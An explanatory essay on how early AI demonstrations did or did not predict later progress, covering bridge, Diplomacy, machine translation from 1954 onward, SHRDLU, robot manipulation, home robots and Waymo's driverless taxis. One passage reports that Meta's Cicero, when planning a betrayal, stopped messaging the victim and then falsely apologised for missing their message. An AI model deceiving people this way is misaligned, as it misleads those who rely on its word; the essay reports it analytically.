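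Wins at cut-down bridge have apparently not extended to the full game. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) describes bidding as critical to success and reports that no known AI consistently outperformed top human players. Researchers still mostly measure new programs against WBridge5, which won its first computer championship in 2005. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), some automatically designed players beat others well over half the time. But one had learned to value higher bids without limit. It kept bidding for all 13 tricks, failed to win them, and lost to WBridge5 by thousands of points per deal.

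Bridge remains unresolved after almost five years. Poker drew much more research, so we cannot tell whether bidding is especially hard for machines or whether too few people have worked on it. Bidding is hard in one way that resembles the Lemonade Stand Game, because a bid is useful only if both partners understand it the same way. A program can share a bidding system with a copy of itself, but it would have to learn human conventions to play with a human partner.

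### Diplomacy without the talking

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, making promises that are not binding, then all reveal their troop movements at once. Researchers began with a version in which players cannot send messages.

In 2019 a team trained a neural network for this version on records of human games. The following year Facebook added search, and its program ranked in the top 2 percent of players on a popular Diplomacy website. In 2021 Facebook researchers trained an agent without human games. It did badly among players who followed human habits because it had learned a different equilibrium. This was the problem from the Lemonade Stand Game, which had done little harm in poker.

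In 2022, Meta, formerly Facebook, presented two Diplomacy systems that learned partly from human play. Diplodocus played without messages, and Cicero played the full game. Cicero used a planner to choose its moves and predict those of other players, and a language model to write messages that fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game.

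Cicero's league result came about two years after the top 2 percent result, but it met a lower standard. Dharna and colleagues describe both 2022 systems as superhuman, but the league result does not support that description of Cicero. The league also used typed messages and short negotiation periods, while many serious players meet face to face and talk for longer.

Cicero's main advantage may not have been its conversation. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, told Dharna and colleagues that the system generally would not lie about its plans. When it intended to betray someone, a filter rejected every honest message as harmful to the plan, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. On the next turn it often apologized for missing the player's message, which worked well if it did so only once with each person. The planning methods behind Cicero had already produced strong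 play without messages, and no silent version took part in the league, so the league result does not show how much the negotiation contributed.

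## Why did early language demonstrations take decades to reach open language?

Cicero could negotiate in 2022 because its language model had learned from large amounts of text. Researchers had started with hand-written rules almost seventy years earlier.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructed how it worked from the developers' later accounts. The dictionary had 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately, and the program used six rules. Most of the 60 or so sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." About a dozen covered other subjects.

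Each dictionary entry had at most two English translations and up to three code numbers. The first code told the program which rule to apply, and the others were clues for the rules attached to neighboring words. In simplified form, the rules were:

1. Swap two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* becomes "major general".
2. Choose between two translations by checking the next word or ending.
3. Check the preceding word or stem for code 23. If it is missing, use the first translation and move it forward one place. If it is there, use the second, which is often blank.
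4. Choose between two translations by checking the preceding word.
5. Choose between two translations by checking the next word for code 25.
6. Copy the first translation and keep the word order.

One of the journalists' favorite sentences was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program handled it like this:

| Russian | Possible English | What the program did | Output |
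|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Rule 6 | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Rule 2: the ending -a has the code for the second choice | angle |
| -a | of / blank | Rule 3: no code 23, so "of" moves forward | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Rule 6 | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Rule 5: the next word has code 25 | the relation |
| -yem | by / blank | Rule 3: no code 23 | by the relation |
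| dlyin-, -i | length, of / blank | Rules 6 and 3 | of length |
| dug-, -yi | arc, of / blank | Rules 6 and 3 | of arc |
| k | to / for | Rule 2: the next stem has the code for the first choice | to |
| radyius-, -u | radius, to / blank | Rules 6 and 3: *k* has code 23, so the ending adds nothing | radius |

The program translated one Russian sentence as "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to ..." The translation reads well, but the program had no general rule for when English needs "the". It printed "the relation" because someone had given the next Russian word a code that produced it. The program did not classify words as nouns or verbs, and the sentences included no questions or negatives. Hutchins concluded that the system could have handled more chemistry sentences with the same patterns, but that the developers had designed the codes for the other sentences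 specifically for the demonstration.

### Three to five years

Leon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, predicted that computers might translate important kinds of text in several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". But he also called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. The New York Times was less guarded, reporting on its front page that the developers expected quick, accurate and easy translation within a few years (Plumb, 1954, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*).

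Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times as many rules, so most new words would have had to fit existing rules. The codes gave little reason to expect this, because many of them were used for only one or two sentences.

The demonstration brought Georgetown about $400,000 in indirect CIA funding over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. But the enlarged team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

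After reading about the demonstration, Soviet researchers had their own small English-to-Russian system by 1956, with 952 English words. Its dictionary labeled words by part of speech and its grammar rules were kept separate, which made it easier to extend to new subjects. A forecaster could have seen this advantage by comparing the two designs, although the Soviet system did not lead to open translation either.

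Rough translation came much sooner than good translation. In 1959 the US Air Force installed a machine that looked up words and phrases in a very large dictionary, and used its output to circulate Soviet technical documents. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that computers translated poorly and made frequent errors, but perhaps translated well enough for a reader to get the general idea. By that standard, the lag after the Georgetown demonstration was only about five years, though the Air Force machine used a different method.

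In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), set up by the agencies that funded machine translation research, concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It noted that the sentences translated in the 1954 demonstration had needed no editing, while the output of Georgetown's newer systems did. Hutchins calls this comparison unfair because the developers had built the 1954 system around a small range of sentences. The newer systems had to translate texts that their developers had not chosen, so their output could look worse even if the technology had improved.

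### A program that could discuss blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, could hold a typed conversation about a simulated table with colored blocks, pyramids and a box, and could move them with a simulated arm. If a user asked for a red block with something on top of it, SHRDLU cleared the block first. The program could work out what "it" referred to, explain why it had made an earlier move, and use a new word such as "steeple" once the user had defined it.

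SHRDLU combined grammar, planning and knowledge of the scene. The instruction "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean two things, depending on whether the pyramid is already on the block. SHRDLU could check which reading made sense in the scene. This worked because the program had a record of every object, and Winograd had written procedures for what each word meant in that world.

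None of SHRDLU's knowledge about blocks helped it with other topics. To discuss a restaurant, it would have needed new procedures for menus, waiters, hunger and payment, and for the many things people take for granted about them. Blocks have no intentions and only a few properties that matter. Most topics have far more to describe, and nobody can list in advance everything a speaker might assume.

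Winograd later became a critic of this approach. In a 1991 interview, he said he had worked through SHRDLU's published conversation line by line. The program would probably have handled similar questions, but he had never tried to make it good enough for other people to use. He said researchers were under pressure to produce something they could demonstrate, and compared the results to Potemkin villages.

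### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 to study machine translation, came to think that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His 1960 paper, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gives the example of a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. He argued that a computer would need a "universal encyclopedia" to know such things, and he dismissed the idea of giving it one as "utterly chimerical".

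A bigger memory would not have answered his objection, because the core of the problem was people's ability to infer facts instantly (Macklovitch, 1995). For example, anyone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows it has more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored those facts separately.

Bar-Hillel also explained why early progress can mislead, a problem he called the "80% fallacy". A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of word meanings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three possible meanings, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. The program has ruled out more than 99 percent of the combinations, but the last four words may take many times as much work as the other sixteen.

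The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credits him with a broader idea, the first-step fallacy. The argument, which Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, applies to AI as a whole, can be set out like this:

1. A method succeeds at a restricted version of a task.
2. The restriction may have removed exactly what the method cannot handle.
3. If it did, improving the same method will not lead to the full task.
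4. Therefore, the early success does not guarantee that the method will reach the goal.

This argument is sound, and both language programs illustrate its second premise well. Georgetown's sentences required no knowledge of the world, and SHRDLU's world was small enough for one person to describe.

Dreyfus says there is no reason to think that AI research is making progress toward its goal at all. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The comparison works only because we already know that trees don't reach the moon, but nobody knows in advance how far a new method can go.

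An early success is no evidence that a method can reach the goal if a dead-end method would have been just as likely to succeed. This was nearly true of the Georgetown demonstration, because the developers chose the sentences and wrote codes to fit them. Success on sentences written by outsiders would have been much better evidence, since a dead-end method would probably have failed. OpenAI Five's early wins at Dota were more informative because its opponents chose their own moves.

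We also cannot use the argument to predict which methods will stall. In the early 1970s Dreyfus saw the same pattern of early success, high hopes and then stagnation in both chess and translation. He was right that the chess programs of the time were weak, but 25 years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching faster and deeper. Unlike translation researchers, chess researchers could measure how much stronger their programs became with more computing.

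Mitchell's examples of the fallacy also include more recent descriptions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step toward general intelligence. She lists conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than expected. Less than two years later, ChatGPT, which used a successor of GPT-3 with additional training, could converse about almost any topic. GPT-3 was a real step toward open conversation, although this does not settle whether such models lead to general intelligence.

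Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's early work for a different reason. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus did tend to make his claims too broad. According to Muehlhauser (2016), he often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s.

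### Were the early forecasters as wrong as people say?

Muehlhauser reviewed past AI forecasts to help the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, decide how far to trust current ones. He read histories of the field and looked up many famous predictions in their original context. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme it was.

Mitchell and many others quote Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough environments or face-to-face service. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained many other errors.

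In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent said computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent said it would take more than 50. The famous optimists did not represent the whole field, so a forecaster who discounts today's predictions because "experts" were wildly optimistic in the 1960s is relying on a biased sample.

Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's 1965 critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He guessed he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. He thought he would probably have sided with skeptics such as Shannon if he had studied it for more than 40 hours. He admitted he could not know this, because he read the old arguments already knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

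### Learning from text

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, IBM researchers returned to translation with a statistical method. They gave a computer a large collection of sentences in French and English, mostly from the Canadian parliament, and let it estimate which words and phrases corresponded. To translate a French sentence f, the program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

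P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term, the probability of the English sentence, favors fluent sentences, and the program estimates it from English text. The second term, the probability of the French sentence given the English one, favors accurate translations. The program could learn from examples when to print "the", so nobody had to write a rule for it.

In the mid-2010s, these systems gave way to neural networks that learned the whole task from translated text. Today's language models learn more broadly, by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them to follow instructions. The same model can translate, answer questions and hold a conversation. Mitchell attributes the success of deep neural networks to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods, none of which researchers had in 1954.

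Current models correctly interpret "pen" in the example of the box in the pen by using the surrounding words, which is close to what the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1949. Bar-Hillel objected that the surrounding words are enough only for a reader who already knows about the world. He was right, but he did not foresee that a program could learn much of this knowledge from text.

As of 2026, general-purpose language models are among the best translation systems. Their translations of ordinary prose between widely used languages often need little or no correction. They are less reliable for languages with little written text and for literature, where style and wordplay matter. People still check many legal and medical translations because a single error can do serious harm. In 2024 the organizers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, concluded that language models had taken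 the lead but had not solved translation, and the next year they chose harder texts.

Dostert was right that computers could translate well, but he was wrong about how they would do it, and he expected useful results in three to five years. Good general translation took more than sixty. Bar-Hillel's forecast was more accurate for the next several decades, but he was wrong to say that no "imaginable" program could understand his example sentence.

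Shannon came closest to anticipating the approach that eventually worked. In remarks from 1961 that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that efficient translation might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function and groups of components worked together. This fairly describes a neural network, although today's networks run on digital computers. He didn't say when such a machine might arrive, and said that designing one might require "very penetrating insights".

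## What did robots in laboratories and on test courses predict about homes and streets?

Robot developers had no record of what people do with their hands comparable to the text that language models learned from, so they have had to program skills manually, train robots in simulation, or collect data with real robots a few hours at a time. Driverless cars took 13 years to go from a closed test course to a public taxi service. Robots that do housework are still being tested, 16 years after one folded 50 towels in a row.

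### Fifty towels out of fifty

In April 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented a two-armed robot that could fold towels it had never seen. Ness (2010) called it an important step toward a robot that could make beds or do the laundry.

A robot picked up a crumpled towel, found and gripped one corner, found a second, then folded the towel and put it on a stack. It succeeded with all 50 single towels and with a pile of five, according to Moreinspiration's *Robot that can fold towels* (2010). But it needed about 25 minutes per towel. Torrone's *Towel folding robot* pointed out that the video ran at 50 times normal speed, so viewers saw a towel folded in about half a minute.

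The robot spent much of its time looking for corners. It could take five minutes to find one before it started on the next, according to the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011). The team then developed a faster method that could also recognize other pieces of clothing. It used only the lowest point of the hanging cloth, the cloth's outline when two grippers held it up, and a model of how cloth hangs.

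The demonstration was reliable because the task was narrow and the robot had no time limit. A rule for finding the corners of a rectangle doesn't help with a bed or a cluttered floor. The robots that later did several household tasks learned them from data.

### A robot hand that practiced in simulation

In 2018 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to any position the researchers requested, using largely the same training system as for its Dota bots. Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a real hand can withstand, so its control network practiced in a simulator, where it gained about 100 years of experience in 50 hours.

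No simulator matches a real hand exactly, and a network can learn tricks that work only in the simulator. OpenAI dealt with this through *domain randomization*:

1. Build a simulated hand and block.
2. For each practice session, randomly vary properties such as the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the motors and the lighting.
3. Train one network to succeed in all these versions.
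4. Run the network on the real hand, which with luck behaves like one more version.

The network had a memory, so it could adjust to the hand it was controlling. For example, if the block slipped more than expected, the network could change the hand's grip.

OpenAI counted how many target positions in a row the real robot hand reached before it dropped the block or got stuck, up to a maximum of 50. When the system used cameras, the median over ten runs was 11.5, compared with 33 in simulation. Randomizing the simulation during training had not closed the gap, but a network trained without randomization had a median of zero on the real hand.

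In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, randomized the training simulations automatically. Training began with a single simulated environment. Whenever the network did well at the edge of a setting's range, such as with the largest cube so far, the program widened that range. The network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

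The network learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube and to flip the cube over in a robot hand. An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed which faces to turn. In the best-known results, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned, while cameras tracked the cube's position. The paper disclosed all this, but critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the publicity made it sound as if the network had learned to solve the puzzle.

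The hand succeeded 60 percent of the time with scrambles that took 15 rotations to undo, and 20 percent of the time with the hardest ones, which took 26. These rates come from only ten attempts. If the rotations were equally hard and independent, a 20 percent success rate over 26 rotations implies that about 94 percent of them went well. To solve the hardest scrambles nine times out of ten, the hand would have needed to get about 99.6 percent of rotations right.

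OpenAI closed its robotics team around the end of 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the work, said in 2021 that the company could make faster progress in areas where it had plenty of data. OpenAI never moved the hand on to everyday objects, so it is unknown whether the laboratory results would have carried over to them.

Its training method is still used, though mainly for a different purpose. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot company Figure, describes training the part of the company's system that controls the robot's body in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, with heavy randomization. A simulator can represent a robot's own legs and joints fairly well, but towels, bedding and the contents of a stranger's kitchen are much harder to simulate.

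### Homes the robots had not seen

Until recently, developers usually tested home robots in the same rooms where they had trained them. The company Physical Intelligence instead tested its model only in places that were not in the training data. *π0.5* (2025) describes experiments in mock homes and, for the most realistic test, in three real homes. The robot did chores such as hanging up towels and making beds.

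The model turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from the type of mobile robot used in the tests. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robots and captioned pictures from the web.

Physical Intelligence also trained versions of the model without some of these sources. With familiar kinds of objects, the full model carried out 83 percent of instructions. Without the data from stationary robots in many other homes, that fell to 57 percent. Removing the web data barely changed the result for familiar objects, but with unfamiliar ones it reduced the share of instructions followed from 94 to 80 percent. A robot could apparently learn a good deal about new homes from data that did not show it doing housework.

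The strongest measured result of 2026 seems to be Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model, published on September 17. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds there, without having trained them in those homes. The robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The evaluation was blind and recorded 237 successes in 420 trials, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

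A model with the same hardware and task data, but without Figure's large dataset of human behavior, succeeded only 9 percent of the time. Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate its predecessor had reached at a single site, although the predecessor had needed training data from that site. This is real progress on the most important restriction, the need for training data from each site, because a company can't send a team to collect data in every customer's home.

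A robot that succeeds at 56 percent of chores will complete three in a row only about 18 percent of the time, if the chores are independent. Figure chose the tasks and reported the results itself. It rented the homes, so there were probably no children or pets around. The success rate also doesn't measure how fast the robots worked, and the laundry milestone in the 2016 expert survey requires human speed.

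Measured trials like this are much rarer than company videos. A few months earlier, Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* showed a robot tidying a living room. A video like that shows that a robot can do the task at least once, but viewers can't tell how many attempts came before it. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the 30 homes, and failures are harder to hide in that much footage than in a short clip.

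Shen and Du (2026) reported in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, that another company's robot, the SeeLight S1, prepared a breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes. It did this in a model apartment, although the first 100 robots had also gone into household testing. In October, Frandino (2026) reported in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. A paid service does not prove that a robot is autonomous, because a person may be controlling it remotely. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that all the humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes at that time involved a remote operator.

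### From Pittsburgh to the desert

In 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University traveled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2 percent of the distance. A camera and a computer kept it in its lane, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. The remaining 51 miles included difficult stretches such as new pavement without lane markings. Bar-Hillel saw a similar problem in translation, where the last few words could take more work than all the others.

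DARPA, the US military's research agency, organized three races for driverless vehicles. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

| Date | Demonstration | Result | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Drive across the United States | Steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles | People controlled the speed and could take over |
| March 2004 | DARPA race, 142 miles of desert | Nobody finished, and the best vehicle covered about 7 miles | No traffic, route supplied as map coordinates |
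| October 2005 | DARPA race, 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 finished | No traffic, route supplied as map coordinates |
| November 2007 | DARPA Urban Challenge, about 60 miles on a closed base | 6 of 11 finished | No pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights |
| October 2020 | Waymo's public taxi service near Phoenix | Regular rides with no driver | About 50 square miles, remote staff |

A forecast based on the 2004 race would have been much too pessimistic, because five vehicles completed a course of similar length nineteen months later. The 2007 race added moving traffic, including cars driven by people, but it left out most of what makes a city street unpredictable.

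Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired leading members of the teams that had won in 2005 and 2007. The project became the company Waymo, which began a taxi service near Phoenix in 2018 with people behind the wheel as a precaution and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Waymo replaced many of the older methods with neural networks but kept much of the approach of the 2007 cars, including laser sensors and detailed maps. It seems fair to call this the same line of work, with a lag of 13 years between the 2007 win and driverless rides for the public.

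Some of the predictions made after the races were close. In January 2008 Larry Burns, the research chief of General Motors, which had sponsored the winning team, said that driverless cars could be on the road around 2018. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Members of the public near Phoenix began riding in Waymo's cars in 2017, but with a person at the wheel. If Brin's prediction is taken to mean cars with no one at the wheel, it was three years too early.

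Executives became more optimistic as investment grew. Brooks collected 20 predictions they made about self-driving cars around 2017. Eighteen gave dates no later than 2025, and none of those had come true by the start of 2026. Many of the predictions were for cars that people could buy and use almost anywhere, so a taxi service in one suburb would not have fulfilled them.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

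By September 2026, Waymo was offering driverless rides in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September, up 50 percent from a year earlier, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

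The service areas are still small compared with the country. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg figures that add up to at least 1,500 square miles at the start of September. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Waymo began adding nearly 250 more the next month. The combined area is about 0.05 percent of US land, though it accounts for a far larger share of US taxi trips. Other companies are behind Waymo in the United States. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in the fall of 2025.

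Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in its five largest areas. Waymo compares its crashes there with those of people driving in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
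| Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and it published the data so that others can check it. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports, which it can't always get, so it may have missed some. If it had missed as many cases as it found, the reduction would still be about 90 percent. The human rate for all injuries is less certain, because it includes an estimate of unreported crashes.

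This is strong evidence about the streets where Waymo operates, but weaker evidence about driving in general. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where Waymo stopped carrying passengers for more than two months in 2026 after several safety incidents. Denver is the first city Waymo serves that regularly gets heavy snow, and public service there began only in September.

Waymo's cars also depend on remote staff. A car can request help when its software can't determine what to do, and staff may, for example, tell it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. In the third quarter of 2026, staff helped at about 162,000 stops in California, according to Hubbard. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles.

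### Why physical tasks take longer

Programs can lose millions of games in training with little consequence. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, while π0.5 had the equivalent of about 17 days of practice on its own type of robot. In Dota or Go, the simulator is the real game, so there are no differences between the two to cause failures after training.

Hardware is another obstacle for home robots. Brooks notes that a driving program controls only steering, engine and brakes, whereas a humanoid has about 80 joints and must keep its balance. He also argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong kind of data for learning dexterity. The robot maker Figure has since added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms, but people still have far more feeling in their hands.

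Rare situations cause most of the remaining trouble. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event on the road, and each occurs once in a million miles. A car will then meet one of them about every 1,000 miles, so it has only about a 6 percent chance of meeting any on a 60-mile test course. Each kind that engineers learn to handle removes only a thousandth of the total, so progress is slow even when every repair works.

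A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm. This procedure had worked for a smaller fleet during smaller outages, but that day the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights, and the staff could not keep up with the requests. Stationary cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service in the area.

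The most basic obstacle is that a short demonstration cannot show a low failure rate. Suppose a robot fails with probability p each time, independently of the other attempts. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate p that is still plausible after n successes in a row is the one that gives such a run a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a system has had n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no more than about 3/n.

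| Record without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 towels | 6 in 100 towels |
| 60 miles without an injury crash | 1 crash in 20 miles |
| 1 million miles without a serious-injury crash | 3 crashes per million miles |
| 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash | 0.21 crashes per million miles |

According to Waymo's figures, human drivers are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. Nobody could have measured how safe the cars were at the 2007 race, because even a perfect run would have been compatible with a crash rate more than 10,000 times the human rate.

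Waymo (2023) described the company's first million driverless miles, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. That was already useful evidence about ordinary collisions. But as the table shows, a million miles is too few to tell whether a car has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, who have about one every five million miles. The current record of 271 million miles is long enough. It includes about 3 such crashes, so the highest plausible rate is around 0.03 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate.

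Deaths are even rarer. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched human drivers, who then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They got this distance by dividing 3 by the human rate. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but the formula doesn't apply because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles stopped at a light.

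The same arithmetic applies to a home robot. Suppose it does 20 chores a day, and its owner will accept one broken dish or flooded floor a year. That is one serious mistake in 7,300 chores, and showing that the robot is that reliable would take about 22,000 chores in a row without one. Figure's trial had 420. The formula also works only if the tests resemble ordinary use, so 22,000 chores in one tidy apartment would not be enough.

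Home robots can fail more often than driverless cars and still be useful, which affects how soon each can become a product. A robot that drops one towel in ten may still be worth having if it drops nothing breakable, but a car that fails to see one pedestrian in ten thousand is not. GM's driverless taxi company, Cruise, was operating in several cities in October 2023 when one of its cars dragged a woman whom another car had just hit. According to Brooks, Cruise was also not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service within weeks and closed the business a year later.

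### Brooks's predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. He has unusual experience of the subject, since one of the companies he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Most of his predictions name the earliest year in which something could happen. The last column combines his July 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, with later events:

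| Prediction | Not before | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo comes close, but Brooks does not count it |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 14 cities |
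| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Brooks knew of none in July, and Figure tested 30 homes in September |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Brooks knows of no dependable demonstration of even one kind |
| Robots in regular use that carry packages from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | Brooks knows of no plausible demonstration |

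Brooks already counts the three predictions for 2028 as correct. He is very likely right about the taxis, since Waymo would have to reach 36 more cities in 2027 for him to be wrong. But Waymo has grown faster than he expected. In January he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten cities during 2026, and it passed that number by September.

Brooks judges that he was a little too optimistic overall, although many people thought him very pessimistic in 2018. That judgment depends heavily on how he scores the taxis. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had ruled out before 2032. He does not accept it as driverless because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do, and he notes that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

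In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion, the commenter bhelkey accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering". Bhelkey pointed out that in 2024 Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California, and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, about 28,000. Bhelkey considers cars that need so little intervention to be driving themselves.

The two sides count different things. A disengagement occurs when the car's self-driving system switches off or a test driver takes over. It does not include a remote worker answering a question, which by Hubbard's figures happens about 50 times as often. Brooks wrote in January that people believed the cars got remote help every few miles. The California data suggest that help is much rarer, although they may leave out brief questions sent while the car is moving.

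The critic has the better case about the 2032 prediction. Brooks's original wording did not mention remote help, and most people would call a taxi driverless if nobody in it or elsewhere is steering. He had a reasonable point that every remote worker reduces the savings from not having a driver, but cost is a separate question, and he added the condition about remote help after the service existed. By the ordinary meaning of his words, he was about eight years too pessimistic.

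Most of Brooks's predictions give only an earliest date, which makes them easy to get right. A prediction that something will not happen before 2032 is correct whether it happens in 2033 or never, so a cautious forecaster can build a good record by choosing late dates. For a few predictions, Brooks also gave a latest date, which is harder to get right. He predicted that some major city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks this prediction is at serious risk of being wrong.

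His skepticism has held up better for robots than for cars. In July he wrote that the "homes" in humanoid videos were like movie sets, with wide walkways and no people around. Figure's test two months later addressed part of this objection by using 30 real homes and counting the failures. It did not show that a robot could cope with stairs, narrow gaps and people in almost any home, the capability he had described. Even if it had, his date for a first demonstration was 2026, and he doesn't expect even an expensive product before 2030.

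Brooks has also predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This prediction will be harder to score than the one about taxis because it doesn't specify what task a robot would have to do to prove him wrong.

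## How did AI get from olympiad geometry to research mathematics?

A failed proof uses only computing time, whereas a robot can break things while it learns. AI went from solving one kind of International Mathematical Olympiad problem to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 34 months. At the Olympiad, high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems in algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry.

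| Date | System | Result | Main restrictions |
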